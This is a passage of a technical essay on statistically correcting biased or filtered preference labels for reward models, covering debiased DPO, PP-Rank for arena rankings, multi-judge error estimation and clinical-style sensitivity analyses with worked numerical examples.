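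Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the correction into DPO's loss, so it can vary with the text. Their method, debiased DPO, starts with the ordinary loss $\ell$ on $N$ comparisons labelled by a judge. The judge also labels the $n$ comparisons that have human labels, and the method subtracts the difference its labels make there:

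$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge-labelled}} \ell(\tilde Y_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\tilde Y_i) - \ell(Y_i)\big].$$

If $h$ is the reward gap that the language model's probabilities imply, DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{h}) - Yh$, so the bracket equals $(Y_i - \tilde Y_i)\,h_i$. The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and otherwise pushes the reward gap towards the person's choice.

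That push does not weaken as the gap grows. A flexible model could therefore lower the loss indefinitely by exaggerating the gaps on the few comparisons with disagreements. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, the limited number of training steps has to prevent it.

The weights $w_i$ adjust for human-labelled answers that come from a different source than the judge-labelled ones. Each weight is the probability of a pair's two answers under the model that wrote the judge-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the source of the human-labelled pairs. If each answer is twice as likely under that model as under the other source, the pair gets a weight of four. When the probabilities are unknown, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and derive the weights from its predictions.

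Xia and colleagues also bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best model's under the same objective. Under their stronger set of conditions, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left\{\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w \rVert\right\},$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the model, $\nu$ is how often the judge disagrees with people, $\lVert \hat w - w \rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights, and $\epsilon$ reflects how well the data cover the possible answers. Halving the judge's disagreement rate has the same effect on the second term as doubling the number of human labels. Under weaker conditions, the first two terms have fourth roots instead of square roots, so they shrink more slowly with more data.

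The guarantee assumes that Bradley–Terry holds and that the human labels follow people's actual preferences. If a filter has removed some of the labels because of the preferences they recorded, the method converges on the preferences in the remaining labels. The weights can't prevent this, because they depend only on the text.

### What the experiments with debiased DPO show

The researchers tested three tasks with deliberately biased judges. For film reviews with positive sentiment, the judge favoured the first answer when the two scores were close. For summaries it favoured longer answers, and for dialogue it favoured text more probable under its own model. The judges agreed with the clean labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training comparisons had clean labels.

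These clean labels also came from models, with a separate sentiment model supplying them for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 used in place of people for the other two tasks. The table gives win rates against the starting model for the sentiment task and against answers from the original datasets for the other tasks.

| Task and scorer | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with all labels clean |
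|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, same model as the clean labels | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on fully clean ones. GPT-6 Luna wasn't used in training, so its scores are the better evidence that the gains aren't specific to one model's preferences. The dialogue gains are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points. These margins don't include variation between training runs.

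Debiased DPO kept its advantage with fewer clean labels. For summaries, debiased DPO with 10% clean labels won 73.4% of the comparisons judged by Haiku, while ordinary DPO with 30% won 72.5%. The weights for different answer sources contributed little. With 20% clean labels, setting them all to 1 lowered the win rate from 74.6% to 74.0%.

The main results show that correcting biased labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected. But they don't include a model trained on the clean 20% alone, so they don't show how much the biased labels add to the clean ones.

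The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the starting model's, and applies a similar correction. Its results were less consistent. On summaries, it beat its uncorrected counterpart 69.8% to 65.6% according to Haiku, but lost 67.0% to 67.7% according to GPT-6 Luna.

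### When the selection probabilities are known

The human sample doesn't have to be a simple random one. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, choose which records experts label, so they know each record's chance of selection. Given the recorded data, that chance can't depend on the unseen label, so the missing labels are MAR by design. By giving more informative records a higher chance, they needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than random sampling for equally narrow confidence intervals. They estimated the effect of a treatment, such as street outreach to homeless people, rather than a preference.

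*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to websites like Chatbot Arena, which use earlier votes to decide which two language models to show next. Its method, PP-Rank, divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair. It also adds the judge's predictions on prompts without votes and uses the weighted votes to correct the judge's errors.

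In one simulation with ten models, the site chose a random pair 10% of the time and otherwise a random pair from the five leading models. Each pair of leading models therefore had a 9.2% chance of selection, and every other pair had a 0.2% chance. A vote on a rarer pair was weighted more than 40 times as heavily as a vote on a leading pair. Without these weights, the leading pairs would dominate both the ranking and the measurement of the judge's error.

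The researchers used real prompts and answers but simulated the human votes with a Skywork reward model. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals for the gap between two models' scores contained the true gap, for whichever pair had the worst result.

| How the site chose pairs | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
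|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Favouring leading models less strongly | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |
| Almost uniformly | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

The judge's predictions alone gave 0% in every case. PPI++ did nearly as badly when the site strongly favoured some pairs, even though the site never selected votes by their outcome. PP-Rank was about as reliable as the weighted votes, but its intervals were 19% narrower and its squared error was 36% lower when the site mostly chose among the top five.

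PP-Rank can also give the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, chosen to minimise the variance. In simulations with judges of varying quality, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. With a better judge, the site could also show expensive models less often. At the same precision, the simulated cost fell by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with one halfway between perfect and poor, and 0.2% with the poor one.

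Human votes are still necessary. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing people a given pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate as votes accumulate. This holds for any fixed judge, as long as people's votes are not fully predictable.

The known probabilities cover which pair the site shows, but not whether the user votes. If users leave without voting when both answers are dull, or if the site later deletes suspicious votes, the chance that a vote ends up in the data also depends on a probability that nobody set, and the correction needs an assumption about it.

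### Correction without human labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels, so a filter on human labels can't bias it. It uses three or more imperfect labels for each item, for example from different language models, and infers their error rates from how often they agree.

Three judges are enough because their yes-or-no verdicts provide as many independent proportions as there are unknowns. The verdicts form eight possible patterns, which give seven independent proportions. The seven unknowns are the share of items whose true answer is yes and, for each judge, how often it says "yes" when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Two judges would provide only three proportions for five unknowns. The analyst must also assume that at least one judge says "yes" more often when the true answer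 is yes than when it is no, since otherwise the data would fit equally well with the true answers reversed.

Once the analyst knows the error rates, a bridge function can rescale each judge's verdicts so they are right on average, as in the earlier example with second votes. Egami and Shin combine the rescaled verdicts of at least three judges in a way that reduces the effect of small errors in the estimated rates.

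The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, given the true label and the recorded features of the item. The judges may all favour longer answers, but they must not make mistakes on the same comparisons more often than the recorded features explain. In the extreme case, three judges give identical verdicts and pick the longer answer 90% of the time. Their agreement would count as evidence of accuracy, and the method would estimate that the longer answer is truly better in 90% of comparisons.

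Egami and Shin acknowledge evidence that language models' errors are correlated. They recommend choosing models from different families, varying the prompts, and conditioning on detailed features of the text. With more than three judges, an analyst can also test whether the pattern of agreement fits the independence assumption. The test is unlikely to detect an error that all the judges share, because every group of three judges would give the same wrong answer.

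Preferences pose a further problem because people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Judge models are given the text but no information about the person. If the recorded features describe the text completely, a judge's verdict adds no information about which answer a particular person preferred. The judges' verdicts may then all reflect which answer is usually considered better, and the method would estimate how often that answer is the longer one. The method is therefore better suited to labels with a correct answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error, than to the 60–40 split in the example.

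## How far could the conclusions move if the assumptions are wrong?

Without an audit, any estimate of the missing preferences relies on an assumption that can't be tested with the retained data. A sensitivity analysis recomputes the result under a range of such assumptions and shows which conclusions change.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The widest range comes from assuming first that every discarded vote was for the shorter answer, then that every one was for the longer answer. In the 1,000-comparison example, the longer answer has 570 retained votes, and 270 votes were discarded. The longer answer's total would be 570 under the first assumption and 840 under the second. The longer answer's true share is therefore between 57% and 84%, whatever the filter did, and the reward gap is between 0.28 and 1.66.

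Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the theory of these bounds, which he began to develop in 1989. For a preference share, his formula becomes

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(R=0).$$

The range is exactly as wide as the share of labels that are missing, which is 27 points here.

A majority holds under every assumption about the discarded votes if its retained votes outnumber the minority's retained votes and the discards combined. The longer answer passes this test by 570 to 430. Heavier filtering can make the test impossible to pass. NVIDIA excluded about half of all annotations from HelpSteer2, and at that rate, even if the retained votes were unanimous, the majority's share of all votes could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

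Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A developer can add assumptions one at a time. For example, if the filter is at least as likely to keep a label for the longer answer as one for the shorter answer, the longer answer's share of the discards can't exceed its share of the retained labels, and the upper bound falls to 78.1%.

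Random assignment narrows the range further. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose data put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The same reasoning applies when a developer randomly sends some comparisons through a looser filter. The loose batch described earlier kept 598 labels for the longer answer and 302 for the shorter, so its bounds are 59.8% and 69.8%. Apart from sampling error, these bounds hold for the strict batch too.

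### Shifting the discards

Most sensitivity analyses use assumptions between these extremes and MAR. The statistician Roderick Little developed pattern-mixture models in the 1990s. Unlike Heckman's model, they describe the retained and discarded cases separately and include an explicit assumption about how the two groups differ.

*Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) applied a simple pattern-mixture model to a survey of 34,446 adults in Zambia. Almost a third had no HIV test result, and people who already knew they were infected were more likely to refuse the test. The researchers imputed the missing results under MAR, then repeated the imputation with the odds of infection for these missing results multiplied by fixed factors of up to five.

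For preferences, the equivalent is to lower the log-odds of the discards by a fixed amount $\delta$:

$$\text{log-odds}(Y=1 \mid X, R=0) = \text{log-odds}(Y=1 \mid X, R=1) - \delta.$$

In the example, the retained log-odds are 1.27. The table shows what each shift implies.

| Shift $\delta$ | Discards for the longer answer | Overall share | Reward gap | Implied retention, longer and shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
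| 0 (MAR) | 211 of 270 | 78.1% | 1.27 | 73% and 73% |
| 1 | 153 | 72.3% | 0.96 | 79% and 58% |
| 2 | 88 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 87% and 47% |
| 3 | 41 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 93% and 41% |
| 3.35 (the truth) | 30 | 60.0% | 0.41 | 95% and 40% |
| No limit | 0 | 57.0% | 0.28 | 100% and 37% |

The longer answer still has a majority in every row, so the direction of the preference is robust. Its strength is not, because the reward gap in the bottom row is less than a quarter of the gap in the top row.

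Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999), in *Adjusting for Nonignorable Drop-Out Using Semiparametric Nonresponse Models*, model the chance that an outcome is missing. They studied an AIDS trial in which some patients left before the final measurement, and assumed that the rate of leaving was multiplied by $e^{\alpha Y}$, where $Y$ is the unobserved outcome. Since $\alpha$ may not be estimable from the data, they treated it as known and repeated the analysis for a range of values.

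For a label that a filter either keeps or drops, the corresponding model multiplies the odds of a discard by $e^{\alpha Y}$. Bayes' rule then gives the preferences among the discards as a "tilted" version of those among the retained labels:

$$P(Y=y \mid X, R=0) = \frac{e^{\alpha y}\,P(Y=y \mid X, R=1)}{\sum_{y'} e^{\alpha y'}\,P(Y=y' \mid X, R=1)}.$$

With two possible outcomes, this model is equivalent to the shift, with $\alpha = -\delta$. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, a study of a trial to help people stop smoking, uses this equivalence. In the example, the odds of a discard are 5 to 95 for the longer answer and 60 to 40 for the shorter. The odds for the shorter answer are 28.5 times those for the longer, and the natural logarithm of 28.5 is 3.35.

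Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Comment*, a published response to the AIDS paper, warned that different assumptions about why patients leave can produce completely different conclusions, and asked whether anyone should adjust for drop-out without a reliable model of it. Scharfstein and colleagues replied that they would not want to throw away costly data without examining it carefully, and that their method covers the whole range of assumptions, from MAR at $\alpha = 0$ to the worst-case bounds at infinite values of $\alpha$.

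However, a shift can create false confidence when a filter is very strict. Suppose the judge model deletes all 400 labels for the shorter answer and keeps all 600 for the longer. Every retained label favours the longer answer, so any finite shift assigns all the discards to it too, and the estimate stays at 100%. Laird and Pauler raised a similar concern about the AIDS analysis, which assumed that the missing outcomes lay within the range of the observed ones. The worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they run from 60% to 100%, which includes the true value of 60%.

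### Tipping points

Clinical researchers often look for the assumption at which their conclusion would change. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* argues that it is easier to answer how wrong MAR would have to be for the conclusion to change than why data went missing. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes tipping-point analyses for the evoke and evoke+ trials, which worsen the filled-in values step by step until the main result no longer holds.

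*The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* gives an example. Patients with chronic spinal pain reported less disability after electrical stimulation, but only 44% attended every visit. The conclusion changed once the researchers assumed that the missing disability scores were 17 to 18 points worse than expected under MAR. Readers can judge whether a difference of that size is believable.

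In the 1,000 comparisons, no shift would overturn the claim that most people prefer the longer answer. The claim that at least two thirds prefer it has a tipping point at a shift of about 1.85, where the odds of preferring the longer answer are about 6.4 times lower among the discarded labels than among the retained ones. The filter's actual shift is 3.35, so the two-thirds claim is false.

### Carrying a shift into a reward model

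To apply this to a reward model, a developer first fits a model on the retained comparisons to predict the human labels. For each discarded comparison, the developer subtracts $\delta$ from the predicted log-odds and converts the result into a probability, which becomes a fractional label. The developer then refits the reward model on all the comparisons and repeats the process for several values of $\delta$. This requires the text of the discarded comparisons, but not their original labels.

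In the earlier two-topic version of the example, half of the comparisons are about programming, with 380 retained labels for the longer answer, 40 for the shorter and 80 discards. The other half are about cooking, with 190, 120 and 190 respectively. The last column shows how often a language model would write the longer cooking answer after training, if it wrote both answers equally often before training and training reached the exact optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

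| Shift $\delta$ | Share for longer, programming | Share for longer, cooking | Trained model writes longer cooking answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 61.3% | 99% |
| 1 | 88.4% | 52.0% | 69% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 44.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 40.8% | 2% |

No shift reverses the programming ranking, but a shift of about 1.23 reverses the cooking ranking. Training magnifies the shift's effect. As the shift increases from 0 to 2, the estimated share of people who prefer longer cooking answers falls by 17 percentage points, while the trained model goes from nearly always writing them to seldom writing them. A developer who reported only the overall share would miss this, because the estimated majority still prefers longer answers overall.

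It is therefore useful to report which pairs of answers change order, how often the trained model's choices change, and the shift at which each change occurs. Using the same held-out prompts for every shift makes the results comparable.

One shift is enough here because the filter depends only on the label. If it also depends on the topic, each topic may need its own shift. Leacy and colleagues allowed four different shifts, one each for people who said they were HIV-positive, said they were negative, refused to say, or had never been tested.

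### Cost, and when weights are enough

Testing four shifts requires four reward models, and testing every combination of four shifts on each of two topics requires 16. Some rankings also change by chance between training runs, so the developer needs a few repeat runs at the same shift for comparison. Training a language model on each reward takes much more compute. To save compute, the developer can reasonably refit the reward model at every shift but train language models only at the ends of the plausible range and on either side of an important tipping point.

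Some questions require no retraining. To find out how accurate an existing reward model would be on the discards, a developer can reweight its results on the retained labels. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives the formula for an exponential tilt, which in the notation used here is

$$E[g(X,Y) \mid X, R=0] = \frac{E[g(X,Y)\,e^{-\delta Y} \mid X, R=1]}{E[e^{-\delta Y} \mid X, R=1]},$$

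where $g$ is 1 if the reward model picks the person's choice and 0 otherwise. In the example with one type of comparison, a reward model that always favours the longer answer is right for 78.1% of the retained labels. At a shift of 2, its accuracy on the discards is 32.5%.

Inverse probability weighting can also simplify refitting, with weights based on the retention rates that the shift implies. At a shift of 1, a label for the longer answer gets a weight of 1.27 and a label for the shorter one gets 1.73. *Multistage Estimators for Missing Covariates and Incomplete Outcomes* (2021) uses a similar tilt, in which a new assumption changes only the weights. If the developer freezes the reward model's internal features and refits only the final score, each shift requires just a weighted logistic regression.

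This shortcut fails if the discarded comparisons include kinds that rarely appear among the retained ones, because there is little to reweight. It also fails if the new labels would change the features. In either case, the developer has to retrain the full model.

The developer can also approximate the trained language model's choices without training it, by sampling answers from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward under the assumed shift. When $\beta$ is small, a few answers receive nearly all the weight, so the approximation is poor unless the sample is large.

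### Choosing a plausible range

An audit sample is the best guide to which shifts are plausible. In the audit described earlier, 7 of 60 discards favoured the longer answer, which gives a shift of 3.3, with a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 4.0. If the same shift applies to both topics, the cooking ranking reverses at a value well below that interval.

Past batches can help estimate the shift if the developer kept a record of the deleted labels. Retention rates of 90% and 50%, for example, correspond to a shift of 2.2. A new judge model or new instructions could change the shift, so old figures need adjustment. Leacy and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used refusal rates from a study in Malawi. They adjusted the rates for differences in testing behaviour between the two study populations, then combined them with expert opinion and their own data.

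Ranges borrowed from medicine can be far too narrow for a filter, because a judge model that deletes labels based on what they record can produce much stronger selection than patients who decline a test. A factor of five, the largest that Leacy and colleagues used for a common shift, would lower the longer answer's share only to 68.2%. The smoking study's grid, from −4 to 4, would have included the true value.

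Other outside facts can rule out some values of the shift. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* lists response rates, known population averages and negative controls (relationships that should be zero if there is no bias). If a developer knows from an unfiltered survey that 55% to 65% of users prefer longer answers, any shift below about 2.1 is implausible, provided those users resemble the annotators.

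Expert judgment is the weakest of these guides, but sometimes the only one. *How much can we learn about missing data?* describes a psychiatry trial in which researchers asked experts how patients with missing scores would differ from the rest, and used the answers to set their range. According to *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness*, such an exercise is meant to represent an expert's beliefs reasonably, not to discover the truth, and works better with few parameters.

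In the 1999 discussion, van der Laan doubted that experts could say how strongly patients' decisions to drop out depended on a future measurement. He proposed fitting a simpler model to estimate a plausible range. Scharfstein and colleagues objected that the range would be either too wide to help or misleadingly narrow because the simpler model was wrong. Developers are in a better position than doctors to judge this kind of dependence because they can inspect the filter. It is also easier to ask an engineer what share of votes for each answer the filter keeps than to ask for a shift in log-odds.

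### Do wide ranges tell a developer anything?

The oldest objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a conservative analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. Little and Rubin agreed in 1999 that bounds seldom help unless very little data is missing. They added that readers want a simple answer and that sensitivity analyses can contradict one another. They preferred to collect enough information about the incomplete cases to make MAR plausible.

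Scharfstein and colleagues replied that a wide range is a reason to report it, because it shows how much a decision depends on beliefs rather than data. They also showed that good background variables narrow the range. In one arm of the AIDS trial, the bounds on patients' average count of CD4 immune cells were roughly 280 and 510 with only one background variable, and roughly 300 and 470 with more.

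Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. The range from 57% to 84% is too wide for a developer who needs the size of the reward gap, but it is enough to identify the answer most people prefer, because it lies entirely above 50%. The range for cooking, 38% to 76%, includes 50%, so the majority preference is unknown and an audit would be most valuable there. A developer who wants to get the rankings right would learn more from 60 new labels on cooking than from 60 on programming.

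However, bounds alone can leave out useful evidence. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, notes that two datasets can have the same bounds even though one contains clear evidence of an effect in part of the population and the other contains none. He recommends reporting estimates alongside the bounds. For preference data, this means reporting the MAR estimate and the estimates under plausible shifts with the worst-case bounds.

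### Choosing when many reward functions fit

A developer has to train on some reward function, even if the data allow many. Most methods pick an arbitrary one that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output whose largest possible error is smallest, and report that error.

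One test used a small simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle, each worth an unknown amount to a person called Alice. The task was to estimate how much she preferred one way of driving to another. Many possible rewards fitted the six pieces of feedback, and her preference under them ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest maximum error was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fitted the feedback could have doubled the maximum error to 1.64.

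In the 1,000 comparisons, the same rule gives a share of 70.5%, halfway between 57% and 84%, with a maximum error of 13.5 points. Tossing a coin for each discard would give the same share on average. The MAR estimate of 78.1% could be off by as much as 21 points. The midpoint is still 10.5 points from the truth, because the rule minimizes the largest possible error without using what the developer knows about the filter.

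The experiment is only a proof of concept. The algorithm treats each comparison as a strict constraint on the reward, so if two people disagreed about the same pair of answers, both answers would have to get equal rewards. A version for preference data would have to use each answer's share of the votes, which the researchers' general framework allows.

Minimising the largest error is one of several reasonable rules. Suppose the average reward of model A is between 0.2 and 0.9, and that of model B is between 0.3 and 0.5. Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses B because its worst possible result is better. Minimax regret, which Manski discusses as an alternative, minimises the largest possible shortfall from the better model. That shortfall is at most 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so under this rule the developer chooses A. If the developer can serve different models to different users, minimax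 regret means serving B to a third of them.

More feedback can also remove the ambiguity if it covers the right comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers suspected that a reward function was poorly determined because some kinds of comparison were missing. After they added 50 comparisons with simulated preferences to each dataset, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

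No published alignment study appears to have run a sensitivity analysis on its own discarded preferences, although the US National Research Council recommends them as a standard part of clinical reporting. The nearest work compares different training sets. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, who proposed Collaborative Reward Modeling, also trained separate reward models on robust, non-robust and ambiguous comparisons and found that the robust ones helped most. Skywork compared dropping labels with flipping them, and Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on hard comparisons. These experiments show which data improve a test score, but not which of the reward model's rankings would stay the same under different assumptions about the discarded labels.
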